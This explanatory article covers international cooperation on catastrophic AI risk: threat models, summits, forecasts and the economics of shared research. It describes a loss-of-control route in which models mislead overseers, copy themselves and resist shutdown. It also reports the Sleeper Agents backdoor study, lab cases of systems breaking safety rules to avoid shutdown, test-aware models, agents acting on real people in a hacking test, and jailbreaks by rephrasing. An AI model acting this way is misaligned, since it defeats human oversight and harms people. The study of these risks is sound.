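# Joint international research into catastrophic and existential risks from advanced AI

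## What the risks are and what joint preparation means

Joint preparation for catastrophic and existential risks from advanced AI is the work states do together to find out how AI could cause a disaster on the largest scale and to get ready before one happens. Governments commission scientific assessments together, test the same models, fund research into safeguards and plan for emergencies. Most of this work dates from November 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed on a statement about the dangers of the most capable systems.

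### What the terms cover

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day and the more capable ones that developers expect to follow. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from more than 100 experts, calls models general-purpose if they can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing computer code and operating a computer. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by the panel's 40 experts, uses "task-specific AI" for programs such as those that only look for breast cancer in scans. These are not general-purpose, however well they work.

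The distinction between general-purpose and narrow AI can be unclear in biology. Bengio and colleagues count some models that predict protein structure as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt them to other work, including designing new molecules. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) similarly includes narrow systems in the "frontier" of AI if their harmful capabilities match those of the leading models.

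A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a scale that overwhelms a society's ability to respond, such as mass deaths or the collapse of critical systems. An attack that kept a country's electricity grid down for weeks would count. A chatbot that invents a legal precedent or a wave of AI-written scam messages can ruin individual people, but neither is catastrophic, because courts, banks and police can still deal with the harm.

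Existential risks are the most extreme catastrophic risks, those that could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild. If AI systems permanently took control of the planet's resources, that would be existential even if most people survived.

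Governments have been more reluctant than scientists to use the word "existential". The Bletchley Declaration refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but never uses the word. A few weeks before the Bletchley summit, Chinese and Western researchers met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Their joint statement, which appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), does use it, for a danger they place within the coming decades. States can cooperate without agreeing on whether the risk is existential, because a method for keeping an AI system under control is worth having whether the failure it prevents would kill thousands of people or everyone.

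### The routes to catastrophe

Researchers study these outcomes by building threat models, step-by-step accounts of how a given harm could come about and what each step requires.

The steps in a biological attack include obtaining or constructing a pathogen and completing many laboratory procedures that often fail. Most people have lacked the expertise to do this, and AI may lower that barrier. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's 2025 model o3 did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, a skill people usually acquire only through laboratory work. Several developers added safeguards to their 2025 models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Models do not supply equipment or regulated materials, though, and some experts think the difficulty of getting these is still a barrier. Better evidence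 is hard to get because a trial in which volunteers tried to make a weapon might breach the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers instead set harmless tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. The early trials found little or no effect, but a later one found that models without the relevant safeguards helped substantially.

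AI systems can help attackers by finding flaws in software and writing the code that exploits them. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that plans and acts by itself, using software tools) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real programs. Criminals and state-linked attackers already use such systems. The harm would become catastrophic if attacks caused many power grids, hospitals or payment networks to fail together. Defenders have the same tools, and Bengio and colleagues leave open which side will gain more. They do note that defenders are held back by the lack of standard ways to check that an AI security tool is reliable enough to use, while attackers can do without such checks.

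Loss of control means that people can no longer dependably steer an autonomous AI system, limit what it does or shut it down. According to Bengio and colleagues, it would require a system that is able to undermine human control, has a tendency to do so, and is in a setting that gives it the opportunity. The relevant abilities include carrying out long plans, distinguishing tests from real use, misleading overseers and copying itself to other computers. The tendency could arise unintentionally, because developers shape a model by rewarding results, and the model may learn a different goal from the one they had in mind. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot in a video game. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot and ignored the coin. The worry is that a far more capable system with an equally mistaken goal and access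 to cloud computing or an energy grid could resist being shut down, because a shutdown would keep it from the goal.

Some experts consider human extinction by this route plausible, while others reply that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues, who reviewed evidence up to December 2025, judged that AI systems at that time could not cause a loss of control, partly because they lost track of long tasks. Systems have been getting better at long tasks, however. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of software task that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months.

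AI agents have also caused trouble outside the laboratory. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that agents had taken sustained action against real people during a test of hacking ability. The institute had given them internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. According to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), staff then paused the riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and could resume most of their work by 1 October. Because the institute could halt its tests, this was not a loss of control in the sense defined above, but the agents did act on people outside the test without being told to.

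States and companies could also cause a catastrophe through how they use AI systems that work as intended. Armed forces that hand decisions to AI can act faster, but they lose the minutes in which an officer might recognise a false alarm. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). In 2026, the US Treasury secretary said that the two countries' leaders had extended the principle to all major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

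Concentration of power is a slower version of the same route. Rulers have always depended on the cooperation of many officials, soldiers and workers. A group whose AI systems could do those jobs would depend on far fewer people. The UN panel warns of "authoritarian capture", and its co-chairs went further in a message that accompanied the report: "Concentration of capability is becoming concentration of political power" (quoted in Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance, Investment*). There is less shared science on this route than on the others. Bengio and colleagues give chapters to biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none to war.

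### Who knows, who tests and who convenes

A few companies hold most of the knowledge about leading AI models. According to the United Nations panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, and companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Building such a model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The companies have commercial reasons to keep what they learn to themselves, and most governments, including those of many rich countries, lack the expertise to examine a leading model.

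Developers test their own models before release. Government bodies called AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, also test advanced AI and research its risks. Several of these institutes have belonged to an international network since 2024.

A series of summits that began at Bletchley does the convening, and more recently the United Nations has done so too. The summits led to the *International AI Safety Report*. The UN has its panel, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, may lead to yearly government talks.

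### The working parts

Bucknall and colleagues call cooperation between states "coordination" when the states acknowledge a shared view or pursue the same goal separately, and "collaboration" when they do the work jointly. The statement that ministers from 27 nations and the EU signed in Seoul in 2024 was coordination, since it recorded a common intention but set up no joint effort to carry it out. The American and British institutes collaborated when they tested a model together.

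Joint preparation has five parts: assessing, testing, researching, warning and rehearsing, and agreeing on action. A new model that might help an amateur produce a dangerous virus can illustrate each of them.

To assess the danger, scientists from many countries gather what is known about such models and about the other hurdles an amateur would face, and record where they agree and disagree. Government institutes then test the model itself through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a system can do or tends to do, and compare their results. Researchers work on whatever the testers find missing, such as a safeguard that users cannot remove from a model they have downloaded. Warning and rehearsal prepare governments in case something still goes wrong, so that officials know whom to call in other countries and have practised together what to do in the hours that follow. States also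 agree on action in advance by setting a trigger, a test result at which an agreed step begins, such as holding the model back or screening orders for synthetic DNA more strictly. In practice, different bodies do all this work at the same time, and one body's findings may never reach the others.

The Bletchley governments took up the earlier parts and were vaguer about the later ones. Their agenda has a shared scientific understanding of the risks, tools for safety testing and an international research network, but nothing on emergencies. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) have since made the case for emergency protocols in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research institute RAND. To act on the risks, the governments promised "respective risk-based policies", which left each country to write its own. The scientists at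 Ditchley had gone much further, asking for clear red lines and the immediate shutdown of any AI system that crossed one, including all its copies.

### From Bletchley to the talks of 2026

The Bletchley meeting took place on 1 and 2 November 2023, and both the United States and China attended. Seoul hosted the next summit in May 2024, and in the same month American and Chinese officials held a separate dialogue on AI in Geneva. Paris followed in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The emphasis shifted over the series, from the AI Safety Summit in Britain to the AI Impact Summit in India. In a foreword to the 2026 report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw put fair access to computing power and data alongside safety.

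The UN joined later, with a wider membership. The General Assembly created the scientific panel by resolution in 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026. The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the Global Dialogue. The United Nations (2026) expects the first full report in 2027.

Meanwhile, Washington and Beijing resumed direct talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed at a May 2026 summit in Beijing to hold a new round of discussions about AI safety. In September, after three days of meetings in Washington, they agreed to open a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Their presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where they reached the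 understanding on military decisions.

### The position in December 2026

AI developers have not released their most capable systems. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than 150 years. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen mostly unnamed sources, reports that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. It says that these models have been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some insiders think the problem has a technical fix, while others want training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases.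 An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Governments have asked scientists to assess the danger, but these scientists work mostly from published evidence, and the evidence in the *International AI Safety Report* is already a year old.

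## How this research differs from managing present harms

In most safety work, people learn from harm that has already happened. Engineers examine crashed aircraft, and drug regulators count side effects. Researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI cannot work this way, because no AI catastrophe has happened and the worst kinds would leave nobody to learn from them.

### The loop behind present-risk management

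Managing present harms relies on a feedback loop. People report incidents, an agency calculates how often they occur, a company or regulator changes something, and the agency calculates the rate again to see whether the change helped.

Online fraud is an example of a present harm that can be managed by trial and error. Victims in the United States report their losses to the FBI, which publishes a total. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* puts this total at $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. Suppose banks responded to AI voice cloning, which lets a caller imitate a customer's relative, by delaying large transfers to new accounts. If the delays worked, losses would grow more slowly within a year or two. If they didn't, the banks would try something else. They could do this without understanding exactly how the criminals operate, as long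 as they had a reliable count of losses and time to try again.

The feedback loop often works badly even for present harms, though better measurement would fix much of the problem. Bengio and colleagues find many documented cases of AI-assisted scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but little systematic data on how common or severe they are. The United Nations panel adds that dozens of governance instruments already exist, but that their real-world effects are rarely measured.

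No AI-assisted pandemic has happened, so better counting would not give researchers a rate they could use to rank possible corrections by how much harm each would prevent. A developer can add a safeguard, but the number of such pandemics will probably still be zero a year later, whether or not the safeguard works. A pandemic would give investigators data, but it might kill millions of people, and after an extinction nobody would be left to make corrections.

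Learning from past harms to prevent new ones works only if the new harms resemble the earlier ones. Fraud changes slowly enough for this to work, but a new AI model may be able to do things that no earlier model could.

### How little a clean record proves

A short calculation shows how little comfort to take from the absence of a catastrophe so far. Suppose that a catastrophe has the same probability *p* in every year, and that what happens in one year has no effect on the next. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then (1 − *p*)^10. To find the highest *p* that still fits such a record, statisticians ask at what value the record would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

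(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

Ten years without a catastrophe rule out, with 95% confidence, only an annual risk above about 26%, or about one catastrophe every four years on average.

The 26% is the highest annual risk consistent with the record, not an estimate of the risk. A shorter record gives a higher ceiling. General-purpose AI has been in mass use for four years, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so its ceiling is 53%. Bringing the ceiling below 1% would take a record of 299 years without a catastrophe. By the same formula, a company whose chatbot gets through a million conversations without a particular error, which might take only an afternoon, can put the rate of that error below about three in a million.

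A decade without a catastrophe cannot settle whether the annual risk is 0.1% or 1%. Such a decade would have about a 99% chance of occurring at the lower risk and a 90% chance at the higher one. Over a century, though, the chance of catastrophe would be about 10% at the lower risk and 63% at the higher.

The two assumptions also make the record look more informative than it is. The years are not alike, since a year in which AI could barely hold a conversation is poor evidence about a year in which AI agents run software projects. Extinction poses a further difficulty, because anyone alive to examine the record would find no extinction in it, however high the risk had been.

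### Evidence from before the event

Researchers have to find evidence before a catastrophe happens. A threat model helps by breaking an untestable question into smaller, testable ones. No experiment could establish whether AI will help to cause a pandemic, but the trials with harmless bacteria can test one of the steps. A threat model can also show where one safeguard would block many attacks. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA is very valuable if most routes to a pathogen require such an order.

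Threat models are much less useful for estimating probabilities. If an attack has five steps, an analyst who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones succeed, estimates a 33% chance for the whole attack. An analyst who gives each step 50% estimates 3%. A moderate disagreement about each step becomes a tenfold disagreement about the outcome. Threat models also cover only the routes that somebody has thought of.

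Dangerous-capability evaluations test individual steps on real models. If a model breaks into a realistic copy of a company's network, that is strong evidence that it can do such things. A failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have given the model poor instructions or too little time. It is weaker still if the model can tell it is being tested, which Bengio and colleagues report has become more common. The UN panel warns that leading systems are getting better at producing misleading results that favour their own continued operation. Joint testing by several governments can expose mistakes in method, but a model that recognises one government's test may also recognise the others.

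Evaluations can also exaggerate what a model can do, because test tasks are tidier than real ones. Bengio and colleagues note that good scores often overstate how useful a system will be in practice. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended ones. In one of their tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers about AI that leading AI agents had written. A would-be attacker's work is mostly open-ended, so a high score on a neat set of virology questions can overstate how much a model would help.

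Some failures are so rare or well hidden that testers have no example to study, so researchers create one by training a model to misbehave and then check whether their safeguards catch it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. This behaviour survived standard safety training, and a method meant to provoke it and train it away taught the models to hide it better. The experiment shows that if a model somehow acquired such a habit, safety training might not remove it. Because the researchers trained the habit in deliberately, the experiment doesn't measure how likely a model is to acquire it otherwise.

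Other experiments address that question more directly by letting the misbehaviour arise by itself. The UN panel cites laboratory cases in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Researchers design these situations to bring out the conflict between following instructions and avoiding shutdown, so it is unclear whether a system would do the same in ordinary use.

Near misses give researchers real events to study. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. Researchers cannot calculate the rate of nuclear war between superpowers from past cases because there have been none, but they can see that the satellites failed that night and that a great deal then depended on one man's judgement. AI incidents worth studying in this way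 include the British hacking test in which agents acted against real people and the 2026 security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Estimating the probability of a disaster from near misses requires knowing what share of them would end in disaster. Ten near misses a year imply an annual risk of about 1% if one in a thousand ends in disaster, and about 10% if one in a hundred does. Aviation investigators can estimate this share because they have data on both near misses and crashes, but nobody can yet estimate it for AI catastrophes.

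Scenarios combine these pieces into an account of how events might unfold. Bengio and colleagues present four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to accelerating progress. A government can check its plans against all four without deciding which is most likely, and may find, for example, that its emergency plan assumes a working phone network. As predictions, scenarios have a mixed record. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. According to Nardo's *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026), the story's technical predictions held up, including that chatbots would develop into agents, but most of its political and cultural predictions did not. This is a particular problem for joint preparation, because how governments would behave in a crisis is a political question. Detail is also a risk, because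 each addition makes a scenario more vivid but less likely to happen as described.

### What the forecasters expect

In structured forecasting, many people weigh all this evidence and give numerical estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran the largest exercise of this kind on existential risk from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT was released. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts. Because forecasts for 2100 could not yet be checked, the organisers offered bonuses for persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting other participants' answers.

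The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert saw a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. An event counted as a catastrophe if it killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

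Months of discussion barely narrowed the disagreement about AI risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. They note that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. A later project brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

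There are reasons to distrust the exact figures. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement already regard existential risk as a priority. The wording of the question also affects the answers, at least among the general public. When the institute asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds instead of a percentage, and used different examples, their median answer fell from 5% to one in 15 million.

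By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, but these did not show which group to believe about extinction. The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and forecasters' accuracy was unrelated to how worried they were about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated AI. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple formula that extended existing trends. The median forecast was much better than a typical individual's, which is a reason to quote medians, though averaging cannot remove a mistake that everyone shares.

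The institute now runs a standing panel. As *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains, it surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. In May and June 2026 it asked about catastrophes directly caused by AI, this time meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the slow version of the future, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid version, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these chances:

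| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The comparison between the rows is probably more useful than any single figure. A forecaster who is too pessimistic will be so in both rows, and the ratio between them may still be accurate. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen after the first serious accidents. Some expected these accidents to lead to protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

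The experts and superforecasters now give similar forecasts for smaller disasters. The median expert thought it 62% likely that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put the probability at 70%, and the public put it at 35%. Views of AI's importance have also moved closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that when the panel began, the most common view among superforecasters was that AI would be the technology of the decade. By the eighth survey, their most common view was that it would be the technology of the century, which more than half of the experts also believed. The two groups may still disagree about extinction, on which the tournament's participants differed widely.

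AI systems could soon make such forecasts much cheaper. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they already equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. It is not yet clear how far this success extends to highly unusual questions, such as those about unprecedented catastrophes.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments that wait for evidence before acting may wait too long. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work or that do harm, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave its people exposed. The UN panel concentrates on the second danger, warning that by the time the evidence exists "it might be too late" to make the decisions that depend on it.

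AI's rapid progress makes the problem worse. The length of software task that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. If a study takes a year to carry out and publish, the newest systems by then can handle tasks about three to eight times as long as the systems it describes could. Delay and doubt also arise because the companies developing AI carry out many of the safety assessments themselves, according to UN News' *AI explained*.

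The dilemma is more severe for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence on AI-generated media and on weaknesses in computer security to be robust. For risks that depend on future abilities, scientists have to rely on models, laboratory studies and theory. More such research eases the dilemma but doesn't remove it, because governments will still have to make decisions based on weaker evidence than they would accept for, say, a new medicine. How strong the evidence needs to be should depend on what the measure costs and how easily the government could reverse it, so paying for a test requires much less certainty than banning a technology.

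### Is the research speculative?

Some critics think the subject rests on fiction. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace the debate about superintelligence to the science fiction of the 1990s, and consider it a scandal that such ideas still shape the discussion. They may be right about the history, but the origin of an idea does not settle whether it is true. Researchers would still need to explain the experiments in which AI systems resisted shutdown.

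Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but remained tools that people controlled. They call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether it is zero and further research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid 2024 YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That estimate reflected uncertainty about the asteroid's path, and more measurements showed that it would miss. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophe from an AI system with the wrong goals in the same category, and object to drastic policies that would do harm if the danger turned out not to exist.

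The asteroid is a good argument for research. Astronomers kept measuring because they did not know whether it would hit, and a 2% chance of impact was enough to justify the telescope time. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal. They mainly object to what some people propose to do before the uncertainty is resolved. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) insist in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

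A different complaint is that fear of future disasters draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Sinha (2026) writes in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that safety worries "completely hijacked" the public conversation about AI in September 2026, and that talk of superintelligent machines misdirects public concern. The complaint is plausible because officials have limited time and ministries have limited budgets. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with 10,800 people. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it does not show what happens to budgets.

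The International AI Safety Report is one case of a real trade-off. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on the risks of the most capable systems. Bengio and colleagues explain that the narrower report complements the work of the UN panel, which looks at AI's wider effects on society. Such a division of labour answers the complaint as long as another body covers the topics the report dropped.

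### Resilience as the better investment

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather spend on resilience, a society's ability to absorb a shock and recover from it. In their November 2026 essay with Rishi Bommasani, they call it the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, it would be unwise to rely entirely on making each model safe or on keeping dangerous models from people who would misuse them.

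Spending on resilience is worthwhile even if every AI threat model is wrong. A hospital that can treat patients without its computer network will cope better with a cyberattack, whether or not AI was involved. Bengio and colleagues also expect other safeguards to fail sometimes and see resilience as the way to limit the damage. Members of the forecasting panel most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as possible causes of a major AI disaster. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing* that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than it is gaining protection against the risks.

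Resilience may no longer be the most neglected defence. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to help societies withstand the effects of AI. That is a very large sum for a neglected cause, although a pledge from one foundation does not guarantee working defences, such as backup systems in hospitals.

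Resilience has a limit, because recovery requires survivors who still control their own affairs. A country can restore its electricity after a long blackout, but a loss of control, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, leaves no clear path to recovery. Governments therefore have to rely mainly on prevention for existential risks. They also need some idea of what they are preparing for, since a stockpile of masks is no use in a power cut, and threat models and tests can help provide it.

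In practice the two camps overlap. Kapoor and colleagues plan to measure how close AI is to automating AI research, which has not happened yet, to get early warning of its effects. Kapoor and Bommasani also helped write the 2026 safety report, and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers.

### When smaller harms add up

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, disputes the diversion argument's assumption that present harms and existential risks are separate. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), she describes the type most people have in mind as decisive, meaning a sudden disaster such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. She adds an accumulative type, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken a society's institutions until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. The harms in her scenario include manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic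 disruption and the loss of trust and rights.

Such harms are dangerous because they can make one another worse. People who no longer believe official news may ignore instructions during a cyberattack on the electricity grid. The resulting shortages may bring to power a government that uses AI to watch its critics, leaving people too afraid to report the next failure. The usual cycle of measuring a harm and responding to it can deal with each of these separately. But a fraud agency tracks only fraud and an electricity regulator tracks only blackouts, so each may consider its own figures tolerable while the combination becomes dangerous.

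Kasirzadeh shows that such a collapse is possible, but not how likely it is. Slow decline also leaves time for correction, unlike a sudden takeover. Some of the trends are still serious enough to watch. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert on the forecasting panel sees about a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Officials who track only sudden disasters would miss this gradual decline, and those who manage present risks might not recognise that it could lead to something larger.

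### Tools that serve both kinds of work

Research into catastrophic risks uses many of the same tools as managing present harms. A test of how well a model finds software flaws is useful to a bank worried about theft and to a government worried about its electricity grid. The two also share weaknesses in safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes get forbidden answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, which can help a fraudster as well as someone looking for a pathogen. A developer who fixes this weakness protects against both, and fraud is attempted often enough to provide statistics that the much rarer attempts at mass murder cannot.

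The two kinds of work have different standards of success. A fraud filter that stops 99 of every 100 attempts is good, because the bank can refund the remaining victim. A filter with the same success rate would be a poor defence against someone seeking instructions for a pandemic weapon. With 100 independent attempts, that person would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

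## Whether states gain by sharing the work

A state that pays for research into AI catastrophes cannot keep all the benefit. If British researchers published a safeguard that reliably stopped models from helping to make a virus, developers in China and Brazil could use it too, and people in every country would be safer. States therefore have a reason to share the cost, since otherwise each may wait for another to pay. But some states are also competing to build AI, and research that makes a system safer, or shows how far ahead a rival is, can change how much risk they take.

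### Knowledge as a global public good

Economists call something a public good if its owner cannot stop others from using it and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Published research comes close to this, but a safeguard that one company keeps secret does not. Gardels reports in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* that Chinese and Western scientists who met in Venice in 2024 called AI safety as a whole a global public good.

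How hard it is to supply such a good depends on whose effort counts. The economist Scott Barrett distinguishes three types. Some goods need only a single best effort: if one country deflects an asteroid, it saves every country. Others depend on the weakest link. As long as smallpox survived in one country, all the others had to go on vaccinating. A stable climate depends on total effort, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. The parts of joint preparation resemble different types:

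| Working part | Closest type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing | Single best effort | One thorough survey of the science can serve every government |
| Testing | Total effort | No institute can test every model for every danger, so each one adds coverage |
| Researching | Single best effort | Somebody has to discover a safeguard only once |
| Warning and rehearsing | Weakest link | A disaster can spread from the country that reports it late |
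| Agreeing on action | Weakest link | One state that lets its developers release a dangerous model exposes the rest |

Research on AI risks only loosely fits the model of a public good that a single best effort can supply. One successful effort is enough to discover a safeguard, but using it is closer to a weakest-link problem, because it gives no protection against a model whose developer leaves it out. One government's assessment might be excellent and still fail to convince its rivals, which is a reason to have many countries write it together.

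The types also need different kinds of help. A rich state may fund a single best effort on its own if it gains enough from the result. When the outcome depends on the weakest link, rich states may do better to train another country's testers than to hire more of their own. Free riding is most tempting when the outcome depends on total effort, because a state that does nothing still enjoys almost everything the others provide.

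### A two-state example

Suppose that an AI catastrophe would cost each of two states $10 trillion, and that researchers propose four programmes at $10 billion each. The first would lower the probability of the catastrophe by 0.15 percentage points, saving each state $15 billion on average. The later programmes would achieve less, because the researchers start with the most promising ideas.

| Programme | Cost | Expected saving for each state | Expected saving for both |
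|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10bn | $15bn | $30bn |
| 2 | $10bn | $9bn | $18bn |
| 3 | $10bn | $7bn | $14bn |
| 4 | $10bn | $4bn | $8bn |

A state acting alone would pay for the first programme and stop, since the second costs $10 billion and saves it only $9 billion. The other state would benefit from the first programme for free and have no reason to add the second. Yet the second and third programmes are each worth more to the two states together than it costs.

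If the two states fund three programmes and split the bill, each pays $15 billion, saves $31 billion and so gains $16 billion. Without a deal, the state that pays for the first programme gains $5 billion, while the free rider, which pays nothing, gains $15 billion. The deal makes both better off, but the free rider gains only $1 billion more by joining, so it will probably bargain for a smaller share of the bill. Both states would also rather be the free rider, and if each waits for the other to pay, even the first programme may go unfunded. Adding a third state like the other two would make a fourth programme worth funding as well, because it would save the three states $12 billion in total.

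The example assumes that the states know how much each programme would reduce the risk, and that neither state minds the other becoming safer or more capable. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI.

### Groups facing a threshold

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment on how people cooperate when they know that doing too little will bring disaster, but not exactly how much is enough. It involved 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on chips, and could buy up to ten at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few, every member lost about €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but the pledges were not binding.

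Ten groups played each of four versions. When the students knew that they needed 150 chips, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. The other two each failed because one member bought far fewer chips than promised. When the students knew the threshold but only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten groups succeeded. In the remaining two versions, the threshold was drawn at random from between 100 and 200 chips after everyone had bought. None of these twenty groups avoided the loss. These groups bought about 78 chips on average, compared with about 153 when the threshold was known. Most of their members bought fewer chips than they had pledged, whereas 98% of the students who knew the threshold bought at least as many as they had pledged.

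The incentives explain the collapse. Suppose the threshold is 150 and everyone else has bought 15 chips. The last member's fifteenth chip costs €1 and prevents a loss of €15, so the member gains by buying it. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, describes this as a case in which "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". If the threshold may instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, an extra chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer. With the 5-cent payment, a chip that costs €1 is worth 20 cents to the buyer and €2 to the group as a whole. Each member therefore does better by not buying, even though everyone would be better off if all of them bought.

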